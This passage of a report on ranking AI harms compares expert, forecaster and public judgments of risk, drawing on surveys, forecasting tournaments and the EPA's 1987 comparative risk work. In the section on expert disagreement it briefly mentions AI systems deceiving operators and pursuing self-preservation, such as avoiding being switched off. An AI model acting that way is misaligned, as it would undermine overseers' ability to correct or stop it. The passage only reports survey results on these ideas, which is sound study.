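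How an organisation recruits its panel therefore affects the estimates it gets. People in a random sample will make both kinds of error in roughly the same proportions as the population they are drawn from. People who have suffered the harm will mostly make the second kind, and if they met through a support group, many of the people they know will be victims too.

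## Errors in expert judgments of risk

Recruitment affects expert panels too. An organisation that picks people for their knowledge of AI will recruit many who earn their living from it, and others who study its dangers because they were already worried. Either the livelihood or the worry could distort their estimates, even if they know far more than the public.

### Employers and interests

Motivated dismissal means discounting a risk because admitting it would threaten one's work, income or identity. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about chemical risks. Toxicologists in industry judged chemicals to be less dangerous than toxicologists in universities did, which is consistent with motivated dismissal. The profession was also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on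 people, which left plenty of room for personal judgment. Similarly, employees at nuclear plants rated the risk of a radiation leak lower than experts did, according to a research summary in *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry*.

AI experts' views also differ by employer. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

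These correlations do not prove a motive. People who distrust AI companies are less likely to take jobs at them, and staff who lose confidence may leave, so the difference could come from who chooses to work there rather than from a wish to protect a salary. Company employees may also know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. Academics have interests too, since they compete with companies for staff and influence, and most of the UCL researchers thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Pew's results make it less likely that the difference arises because academics distrust institutions in general, since the two groups had similar confidence in the government.

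The UCL results also include some evidence against motivated dismissal. If company researchers played down whatever might embarrass their employers, they should worry less about job losses and object less to companies training models on other people's work. But 9% of them named jobs as their main worry, compared with 7% elsewhere, and they were also more worried about hype. Among company researchers, 43% wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission before training on their work, which was not significantly different from the 47% in universities. The results on environmental harm are more consistent with motivated dismissal, because almost no company researchers named it, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations.

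When people with a stake in a technology give lower estimates of its risk, those estimates may still be more accurate. *Estimating everyday risk* cites a study in which cardiologists gave lower estimates of patients' risk of heart disease than general physicians did, and were more accurate. Similarly, industry toxicologists could have been right about some chemicals.

Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the same people before and after they change employers. If their estimates fell after they joined a company, their earlier views could not fully explain the difference, although they might have learned something reassuring there. Comparing their estimates with what later happened would help show whether they had. Until someone does this, it is sensible to report results separately by employer, as Pew did.

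### People who choose to study a risk

Risk specialists also have a stake in these judgments, because their funding and standing depend partly on other people taking the risk seriously. They may overestimate the risk even without that motive. Someone who reads every working day about ways an AI system could deceive its operators will recall examples easily, so the availability effect should apply to specialists as well. Specialists are also self-selected, since people rarely devote a career to a danger they consider trivial.

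In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

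| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
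| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers were much more worried than the other two groups, but they made up only 9.3% of the sample. Each of their nine average scores is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. The industry respondents were the most likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is consistent with motivated dismissal, but they were also the least likely to think that safety work wastes time.

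Experts also select themselves by choosing whether to reply. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only half of the people he contacted held this view, but 15% of them replied compared with 5% of everyone else, the response rate would still be 10% and 75% of respondents would agree. Nobody knows whether this happened, but a result like 77% is compatible with an evenly divided profession. The Delphi study has the same weakness.

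In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, chosen for their record of unusually accurate short-term predictions rather than their interest in these threats. The experts thought catastrophes were much more likely than the superforecasters did. This could be because people who are already alarmed about a threat are more likely to become experts on it, or because the experts knew about dangers that the superforecasters had not understood.

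Selection may have the opposite effect on people who build AI, leaving them less worried than equally knowledgeable outsiders, because a student who thinks the technology could kill millions has a reason to choose a different career. An organisation that consults only AI researchers, or only risk specialists, therefore cannot assume that its panel is neutral. Consulting both would at least show how much the answer depends on who is asked.

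### What experts don't know about each other's fields

Experts may also misjudge a risk because it lies outside their speciality. To test this, Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

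| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field's abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well. The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge. They were slightly less familiar with the machine learning ideas, especially the more difficult ones.

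People who were familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The handful of safety researchers, who were both knowledgeable and very worried, could have produced much of that correlation. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Finally, 51% of participants agreed that advanced AI systems would develop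 drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them accepted much of what instrumental convergence predicts without knowing the term.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three passages, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about powerful technologies. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed with any of the passages. The warnings should have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, although five minutes of reading does little to make someone familiar with a field.

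The experts' answers were also less polarised than Field's two camps might suggest. He describes one camp as seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. But 43% of the sample thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention.

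O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. The people who run the tests know how many results they had to discard or interpret, while managers, officials and customers may see only the conclusions. On this view, a policy specialist may be confident in an estimate of an AI risk partly because they have not run the tests themselves.

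O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports MacKenzie's claim, because AI researchers held more varied and uncertain views than public debate suggests. But people who disagree may each be sure of their own view, so varied opinions don't show uncertainty. The survey also compared researchers mainly with the general public, while MacKenzie's claim is about people between those two groups. A proper test would be to ask engineers, their managers and policy advisers for the same estimate, with a range around it, and see whose ranges were widest.

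### Whether experts judge risks more accurately

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' judgments of risk with those of lay people. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones had not separated expertise from social and demographic differences that are known to affect judgments of risk. For example, if most experts in a study are men and men tend to see less danger, the experts will seem less worried because of their sex and not their knowledge.

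The lack of good evidence that experts judge risks better than lay people does not show that they are no better, because hardly anyone had tested it. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) point out in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* that only one earlier study had compared how accurately the two groups judged the size of risks. Its 15 experts came closer than lay people to the true annual numbers of deaths. Wright and colleagues ran a larger test with insurance underwriters, who assess risks professionally, and university students. Both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well but had trouble with the numbers. Wright and colleagues questioned whether it is sensible to assume that professional risk assessors are better at judging the size of a risk.

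This distinction matters for an AI harm taxonomy because developers need numerical estimates as well as an order. In the earlier example of three risks, the ranking depended on self-harm being twenty times as likely as bioweapon assistance. A panel that could only judge which of the two was more likely could not have provided that figure.

*Do expert assessments converge?* summarises research showing that experts, like lay people, are overconfident and prone to anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. The Delphi study may have encouraged anchoring by showing participants their earlier answers, so a poor first guess could have persisted for three rounds.

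### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasts offer a fairer test than opinions because events eventually settle them. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, so one surprise proves little, but a long record can reveal a bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Some of the results were as follows:

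| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did |
| Average chance given to what happened on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
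| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on these two climate technologies. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology. The four AI questions are also closely related, because a jump in the ability of language models would raise scores on all of them, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

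Across all 38 questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is better evidence for expertise than Rowe and Wright found, although individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good argument for consulting a group.

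More recent results favour AI experts over superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with different groups' forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. A panel of experts surveyed in 2025 was only slightly closer. Its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

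Company leaders made the best forecasts in Todd's comparison, though they predicted events slightly too early. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18. They have the strongest financial reason to exaggerate what AI can do, but anyone who had dismissed their forecasts for that reason would have been less accurate. Someone's stake in the answer is a reason to check their judgment, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

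Todd chose which forecasts to score, and others have found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 40% on a test of very hard mathematics, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast was 13 percentage points too low on a test of using a computer. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, the skill most directly linked to harm, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

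Experts may already have lost their lead over superforecasters. In spring 2026, the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, which also includes superforecasters and members of the public, answered new questions about the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time the task would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

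### From capabilities to harms

An expert's good record of forecasting what AI can do is some evidence that they also judge harms well when those harms depend on new capabilities. An expert who expects AI to remain bad at hacking will probably underestimate the risk of cyberattacks. But a harm also depends on whether anyone uses the capability, how well defences work and how governments respond. Biased hiring software needs no new capability, so the harm it does will depend mostly on which employers buy it and whether anyone makes them test it.

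Two forecasters might estimate the chance that a new model will cause a wave of serious cyberattacks. The first gives a 90% chance that the model will have the necessary skills and a 10% chance that attacks will follow if it does, or 9% overall. The second gives 30% and 60%, or 18% overall. If the model turns out to have the skills, the first forecaster predicted its capabilities better. The important question is then whether attacks will follow, and having predicted the capabilities better is only weak evidence about whether 10% or 60% is the better estimate.

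Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows that an expert can predict AI's technical progress much better than its harms. In 2021, Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote an essay describing the world up to 2026. He reviewed it five years later in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what held up, including the prediction that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents. The essay also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided along ideological lines, and AI persuasion that changed people's political views, but these mostly did not happen. Someone who had trusted the essay's predictions of harm because its technical predictions were good would have given disinformation too high a priority.

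Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, even though many of them had badly underestimated the technology. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the Forecasting Research Institute could not use that accuracy to decide whether the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters were more credible.

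Developers could ask an AI system to estimate the risks instead, since AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system outranks superforecasters even on questions taken from prediction platforms, many of which require judgment about one-off events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next task is to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional questions about what would follow if something else happened. The Delphi study's questions were conditional, because experts had to estimate the chance of catastrophe if nobody added new measures against AI risks. If governments do add measures, nobody will be able to check those estimates directly.

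Forecasts of AI harm are harder to score than forecasts of AI capabilities. Anyone can look up a model's result on a mathematics test, but in 2030 people may still disagree about whether AI caused $100 billion in fraud. Forecasters who rarely find out whether they were right have little chance to improve. Judgments of severity are even harder to score, because no future event will settle how many lost jobs are as bad as one suicide.

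## Arguments over who should decide which risks matter

No future event can settle how severe a harm is, so an organisation that ranks harms also has to decide whose view of severity counts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in the 1980s, when its staff compared the agency's priorities with their own estimates of risk. They published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987), and the argument that followed applies equally to lists of AI harms.

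### Ranking 31 environmental problems

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how the agency's staff ranked environmental problems. About 75 managers and experts divided the problems into 31 areas and spent roughly nine months comparing them. Four groups each ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. They then compared their rankings with the agency's efforts and with national opinion polls.

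| Problem | Staff's estimate of the risk | Public concern | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon and other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Pesticides | High or medium for most types of risk | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

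Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. According to *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure*, it ranked alongside workers' exposure to carcinogens at the top of the list of cancer risks, yet the agency was doing little about it. EPA staff concluded that the agency's overall priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks.

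This is partly because Congress responds to voters and the EPA has to carry out what Congress enacts. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, pointed out that about a dozen environmental laws, each with its own philosophy and standards, left the EPA little freedom to compare risks across programmes. Clarke reports in *Comparative Risk* that 70% of the EPA's $6 billion budget for 1990 went to building sewage treatment plants and cleaning up abandoned waste sites.

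The mismatch did not prove that the agency had its priorities wrong. The staff had estimated the risks that remained under existing controls, so water pollution from factories ranked low partly because the EPA had spent years reducing it. Morgenstern accepted that the agency might have to continue that work just to keep the risk low. Waste sites were harder to explain, because their risks looked low even where nobody had done much about them. The staff also did not consider how easy each risk was to reduce, and a medium risk that costs little to remove may deserve attention before a high one that nobody knows how to reduce.

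### Value choices inside the ranking

The staff relied mostly on judgment, though they had expected to rely on data. For example, they had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk. Hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category, but the staff had little or no data on them. They had to guess whether the agency had studied the worst chemicals first, in which case the rest might add little to the total risk, or whether the 30 might be only a small part of the problem.

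Other choices were about values, such as whether a death in the distant future should count for less than a death today. Economists often discount future losses by a fixed percentage a year, and at 5%, a death 50 years from now counts for about an eleventh of a death today. This would push slow problems such as global warming down the list, whatever the scientific evidence about them.

The staff never merged their four rankings, because that would have meant deciding how many cases of cancer are as bad as a dead lake. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. The staff also ignored whether people had chosen a risk, whether it was familiar and whether it was spread fairly across groups, although psychologists had found that the public cares about all three. Some of the disagreement between the staff and the public therefore came from what the staff chose to measure.

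William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to review the work. In the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), 39 scientists and other specialists supported setting priorities by risk but criticised the 1987 ranking. Its categories mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and the people exposed to it, and left out the loss of natural habitats. The health data were too thin to support a full ranking, so the advisers identified only four health problems for which the evidence of high risk was strongest. Among ecological problems, they put habitat loss, extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in the top group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the bottom one.

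The advisers also wrote that values "always will — and should" influence rankings like these. No amount of data would show whether a risk to infants is worse than the same risk to old people. They thought that the public's views often reflected a concern for justice and equity, which government has a duty to protect, and that science should not be the only basis for policy.

Critics thought this concession did not go far enough. EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) printed a debate in which Lawrie Mott, a scientist at an environmental campaign group, argued that a comparison of risks cannot show when one group benefits from an activity and another bears the danger, or reflect a decision to protect children first. Mott also objected to ranking itself, because problems below the cut-off would get no attention, and wanted the government to find more money instead. That objection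 is weaker, because an agency that refuses to rank its problems will still run out of money before it has dealt with all of them, and something other than an open comparison will then determine which ones it neglects.

Many states and cities copied the exercise anyway. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, counted more than 40 completed projects, no two of which used the same list of problems. For example, the EPA's staff had treated outdoor air pollution as three problems, while Vermont treated it as one. Clarke reports that the state and local projects tried to include public values as well as technical information. In Washington State, 34 members of a public advisory committee worked with officials from 19 agencies, and the environment department later moved $6.8 million from lower risks to higher ones.

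### Whether officials may ignore public fears

People who wanted the government to weigh the costs and benefits of every environmental rule later used the 1987 report to support their case. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, made a careful case for this approach in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He thinks a democratic government should respect what people value, but need not act on their mistakes about facts. If people fear a chemical because they wrongly believe it kills thousands, banning it will not give them the safety they want. Sunstein would therefore give more authority to experts who use cost-benefit analysis and are insulated from political pressure.

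Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, reply that this is wrong about where fears come from. In their view, people tend to believe whatever fits their idea of a good society. Someone who admires business and dislikes regulation will be reluctant to accept that industry is dangerous, because that would be a reason to regulate it, while someone who distrusts business will accept the same claim readily. If they are right, cost-benefit analysis corrects errors but also screens out people's views about how they want to live together.

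There is good evidence that politics affects beliefs about risk. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans thought that human activity was warming the planet. Better reasoning does not necessarily close such gaps. In a 2017 experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of invented results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half answered correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When a similar table was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped people much more if the correct answer matched their political views.

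In his rejoinder, *Misfearing*, Sunstein argued that this is still a kind of error. He attributed it to ordinary limits on human reasoning, since people trust the beliefs of their own group and let their moral commitments affect how they see the facts. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as errors.

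The gun control experiment partly supports both sides. It supports Kahan's claim that values drive many factual beliefs, and that better reasoning alone may not correct them. But the people who misread the table were wrong, whatever their motives. A voter who supports a law because they think it will reduce crime does not get what they wanted if crime goes up. So even if a belief expresses someone's values, acting on it may not serve those values.

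Sunstein's rule works well if people would change their minds once they knew the facts. Suppose parents oppose facial recognition in a school because they think it misidentifies one pupil in ten, and the true figure is one in 10,000. Some may drop their objection when they learn this. Others may still object because they don't want a school to track children at all, and Sunstein's rule would require officials to respect that objection. The rule is harder to apply to parents who refuse to believe the new figure. Officials would have to guess what these parents would want if they accepted it, and the guess could easily reflect the officials' own values.

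The EPA's rankings raise the same difficulty. Nobody is to blame for radon, whereas a company usually created the waste in a chemical dump. Mark Sagoff, a philosopher who took part in the EPA Journal debate, noted that lightning killed more than 200 Americans between 1987 and 1989 while terrorists killed none, but people worried more about terrorism. He thought this was reasonable because terrorism also expresses contempt for the principles of civil life. People who know that radon kills more people than waste dumps do, but still want the dumps cleaned up first, may be making a similar judgment. Nobody could tell from the polls which people were making that judgment and which had never heard that radon causes lung cancer.

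Cost-benefit analysis takes some values into account. Economists usually put a price on preventing a death by looking at what people will pay, or accept in wages, for a small change in their own risk. This measures how much people value their own safety, but not how much they resent a company that endangers them without asking. In the same debate, an executive at Monsanto, a chemical company, wrote that it had pledged to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% although its data showed no danger to health. If the data were right, a standard analysis would count most of the money spent on the cuts as wasted. The company's neighbours, who had good reason to check the data, might disagree even if they accepted it.

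Kahan and colleagues suggest what they consider the best defence of Sunstein's programme. If fears express rival visions of society, a government that acts on them will often impose one group's vision on everyone else. Expert analysis may keep such conflicts out of the law. AI bias is an example, since right-leaning and left-leaning American news outlets complain about opposite kinds of it. A developer that simply responded to public anger would have to take a side. If it counted how many equally qualified applicants its hiring software rejects, both sides would at least have something to check, although someone would still have to decide what "equally qualified" means.

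### The case against expert paternalism

Expert paternalism means overriding people's own account of what harms them on the grounds that experts know better. It would be paternalistic to tell users grieving for a discontinued AI companion that they have lost only a piece of software, and to leave their grief off the list of harms for that reason. Experts can correct people's facts without being paternalistic, and they may know how the software worked, but the users know more about what losing it was like.

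In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways people can be wronged as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of a wrong, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. For example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and officials turned her down. Other women recognised her story, and the activists who took up her case settled on the term "sexual harassment".

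A harm taxonomy can contribute to either injustice. For example, the Delphi expert who thought that affected people already believed false things from television may have judged them fairly or out of prejudice. A taxonomy without a category for a harm also makes that harm harder to report. If an incident form offers only physical, financial and privacy harms, someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may have nowhere to describe the problem, and the organisation may then take the lack of reports as evidence that the problem is rare.

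Fricker's argument supports asking affected people before settling the categories, because a survey that offers only the experts' categories cannot reveal what is missing from them. Her argument does not require anyone to believe every complaint, since a listener who doubts a claim because the evidence is against it does the speaker no injustice.

The sociologist Brian Wynne found a practical problem with ignoring such people when he studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. Scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which bind caesium, but the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where plants kept taking it up.

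The scientists also tested whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce the contamination, using sheep kept in fenced plots. Farmers told them hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen. The scientists went ahead and later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. Evaluators of AI systems could make a similar mistake. If they judged a delivery company's algorithm by its average pay per trip, they might miss the unpaid time riders spend waiting outside restaurants, which any rider could have told them about.

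Wynne studied only one case, in which the scientists made conspicuous mistakes, so his study cannot show how often local knowledge is better than expert knowledge. The farmers and the scientists also knew about different things. The farmers understood their sheep and land, but they could not detect caesium without the scientists' instruments.

### What affected people can get wrong

The Cumbrian case also shows how hard it can be for affected people to identify a cause. Many farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl. Scientists could test this because the mixture of caesium isotopes changes with age, and they eventually attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl. The rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.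 The farmers were right to be suspicious, but they could not have worked out from their experience of farming how much came from each source. Similarly, a rejected job applicant may be right to blame an algorithm but unable to confirm it from experience.

People also cannot report a harm that has not happened. In the polls that EPA staff compared with their own rankings in 1987, the public ranked global warming among its lowest environmental concerns, and most of the people it would affect were children or had not been born. A panel of people chosen because AI had harmed them would also miss harms that have not happened yet. Expert measurement can miss them too. In the EPA Journal debate, the risk scientist Bernard Goldstein warned that a budget based on measurable risks may neglect prevention, because nobody can measure a problem that has not yet developed.

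Finally, affected people may care too little about everyone else. Morgenstern observed that a homeowner who lives near a hazardous waste site is not impressed to hear that the EPA will clean up more dangerous sites first. It is reasonable for the homeowner to ask for a cleanup, but an agency that set its priorities by such requests would help those who complained most effectively. The people near the worst site might be poorer or less organised, or might not know about the danger.

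These are good reasons not to let one affected group set the whole list, but they don't show that experts should set it instead. Experts may be the first to foresee a danger to future people, but nobody has chosen them to speak for those people. Their methods can also neglect the future. The Science Advisory Board criticized the practice of discounting the future value of natural resources, which it thought led to policies that used up irreplaceable resources.

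### Dividing probability from severity

A common compromise is for experts to estimate how likely each harm is and for affected people to say how bad it would be. American regulators adopted a similar distinction in the 1980s between assessing a risk, which was a job for scientists, and deciding what to do about it. Its appeal is that events can eventually show whether a probability was accurate, and people who have been through a harm know firsthand what it was like. The compromise would also seem to satisfy both Sunstein, who wants accurate facts, and those who want people's values to count.

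The main weakness of relying on experts is that they have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this decision already involves values. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms but makes scientists more likely to miss real dangers, so the right standard depends partly on how bad each mistake would be.

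Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, describes a case in which the standard of evidence mattered a great deal. In the late 1970s, the American workplace safety regulator tried to cut the legal limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator first had to show that the existing risk was "significant". The regulator spent most of a decade gathering evidence and then proposed the same limit again in 1987. Two of its researchers estimated that the delay would cause 275 extra deaths from leukaemia and another cancer. (Other estimates for leukaemia alone ranged from 30 to more than 1,000.)

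The judges had reason for caution because thousands of substances in American workplaces were suspected carcinogens. Justice Stevens feared that strict limits on all of them would impose enormous costs for little benefit. But Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that the ruling placed the burden of uncertainty on workers. A lower standard of proof would have moved some of that burden to companies and their customers, and no standard would have been neutral between them and the workers.

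Defenders of the compromise can reply that experts can report a probability and leave others to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss of L that has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/L. That threshold is 10% if the loss is ten times the cost of the precaution, and 1% if it is 100 times the cost. Experts could supply p without making value judgments, and affected people could supply L.

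Douglas answers that experts make similar choices before they arrive at a probability. Her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, so even a pathologist who only wanted to report the numbers had to risk either overstating dioxin's danger by counting them as tumours or understating it by leaving them out.

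Testing an AI system involves many borderline cases of this kind. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations between a chatbot and distressed users. The chatbot clearly encourages self-harm in 10 and says something ambiguous in another 40. The rate is 1% if the reviewers count only the clear cases and 5% if they also count the ambiguous ones. In the invented example near the start of this report, cutting the chatbot's probability to a fifth would move it from first to last on the affected people's list, even though their severity scores had not changed. The experts would have changed those people's priorities by choosing which cases to count, without anyone noticing.

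Severity scores depend on facts too. To judge how bad the restrictions would be, Cumbrian farmers needed to know how long they would last, and the official answer was wrong. The Science Advisory Board noted that few people would pay to protect plankton, although valuable ecosystems depend on it. Someone who gives its loss a low score may care about those ecosystems but not know that they need plankton. Similarly, a user asked how bad it would be to lose a skill by relying on an AI assistant may need to know how long people usually take to relearn it.

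The compromise can still work if experts show how much their choices affect the priorities. They can estimate each probability twice, once with a strict rule for counting evidence and once with a loose one. If the order of priorities is the same both times, the choice of rule makes no practical difference, and affected people can leave it to the experts. If the order changes, the people a missed danger would harm should help choose the rule, along with those a false alarm would harm. Experts should also explain the likely consequences of each harm before anyone scores its severity.

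Only experts can answer some questions, such as how much of the caesium came from Chernobyl. Experts would also have to estimate the probability of a biological attack, without any victims' experience to draw on, but the general public could score its severity, since almost anyone might be a victim. The standard of evidence could also differ between harms. The Science Advisory Board recommended acting on incomplete data against some widespread and long-lasting dangers, and compared the cost to an insurance premium. A developer could likewise act on incomplete data about biological weapons, but require stronger evidence before restricting a feature whose worst effects are minor and easy to reverse.

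## Methods for combining expert and affected people's rankings

An organisation that wants both experts and affected people to influence its priorities needs a way to combine their judgments into one list, or a rule for when to keep two lists. Researchers in medicine and environmental policy have tried several methods, and there is far more evidence about how these work in those fields than in AI. With every method, the organisers keep some power because they write the questions and usually decide what to do with the answers.

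### Deliberative risk ranking

Most of the American states and cities that copied the EPA's 1987 ranking never checked whether a second group would have reached the same result. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a more systematic method developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Experts define the risks, choose the features to compare, and summarise each risk in the same format. Lay people, or any other group, then rank the risks.

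The researchers tried the method on 22 risks to pupils at an imaginary American school, Centerville Middle School. The risks included food poisoning, lightning, school bus accidents and self-inflicted harm. Fischhoff and Willis write in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that the summaries covered 11 features of each risk, including deaths per year, the greatest number of deaths in a single episode, the chance of death for the pupil at highest risk, and how far pupils or parents could control their exposure. Where numbers were uncertain, the summaries gave low, best and high estimates.

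The ranking has five steps:

1. Participants read the summaries and rank the risks alone, before any discussion.
2. They say how much each feature matters to them, and the organisers work out the ranking that those answers imply.
3. Participants compare the two rankings and think about why they differ.
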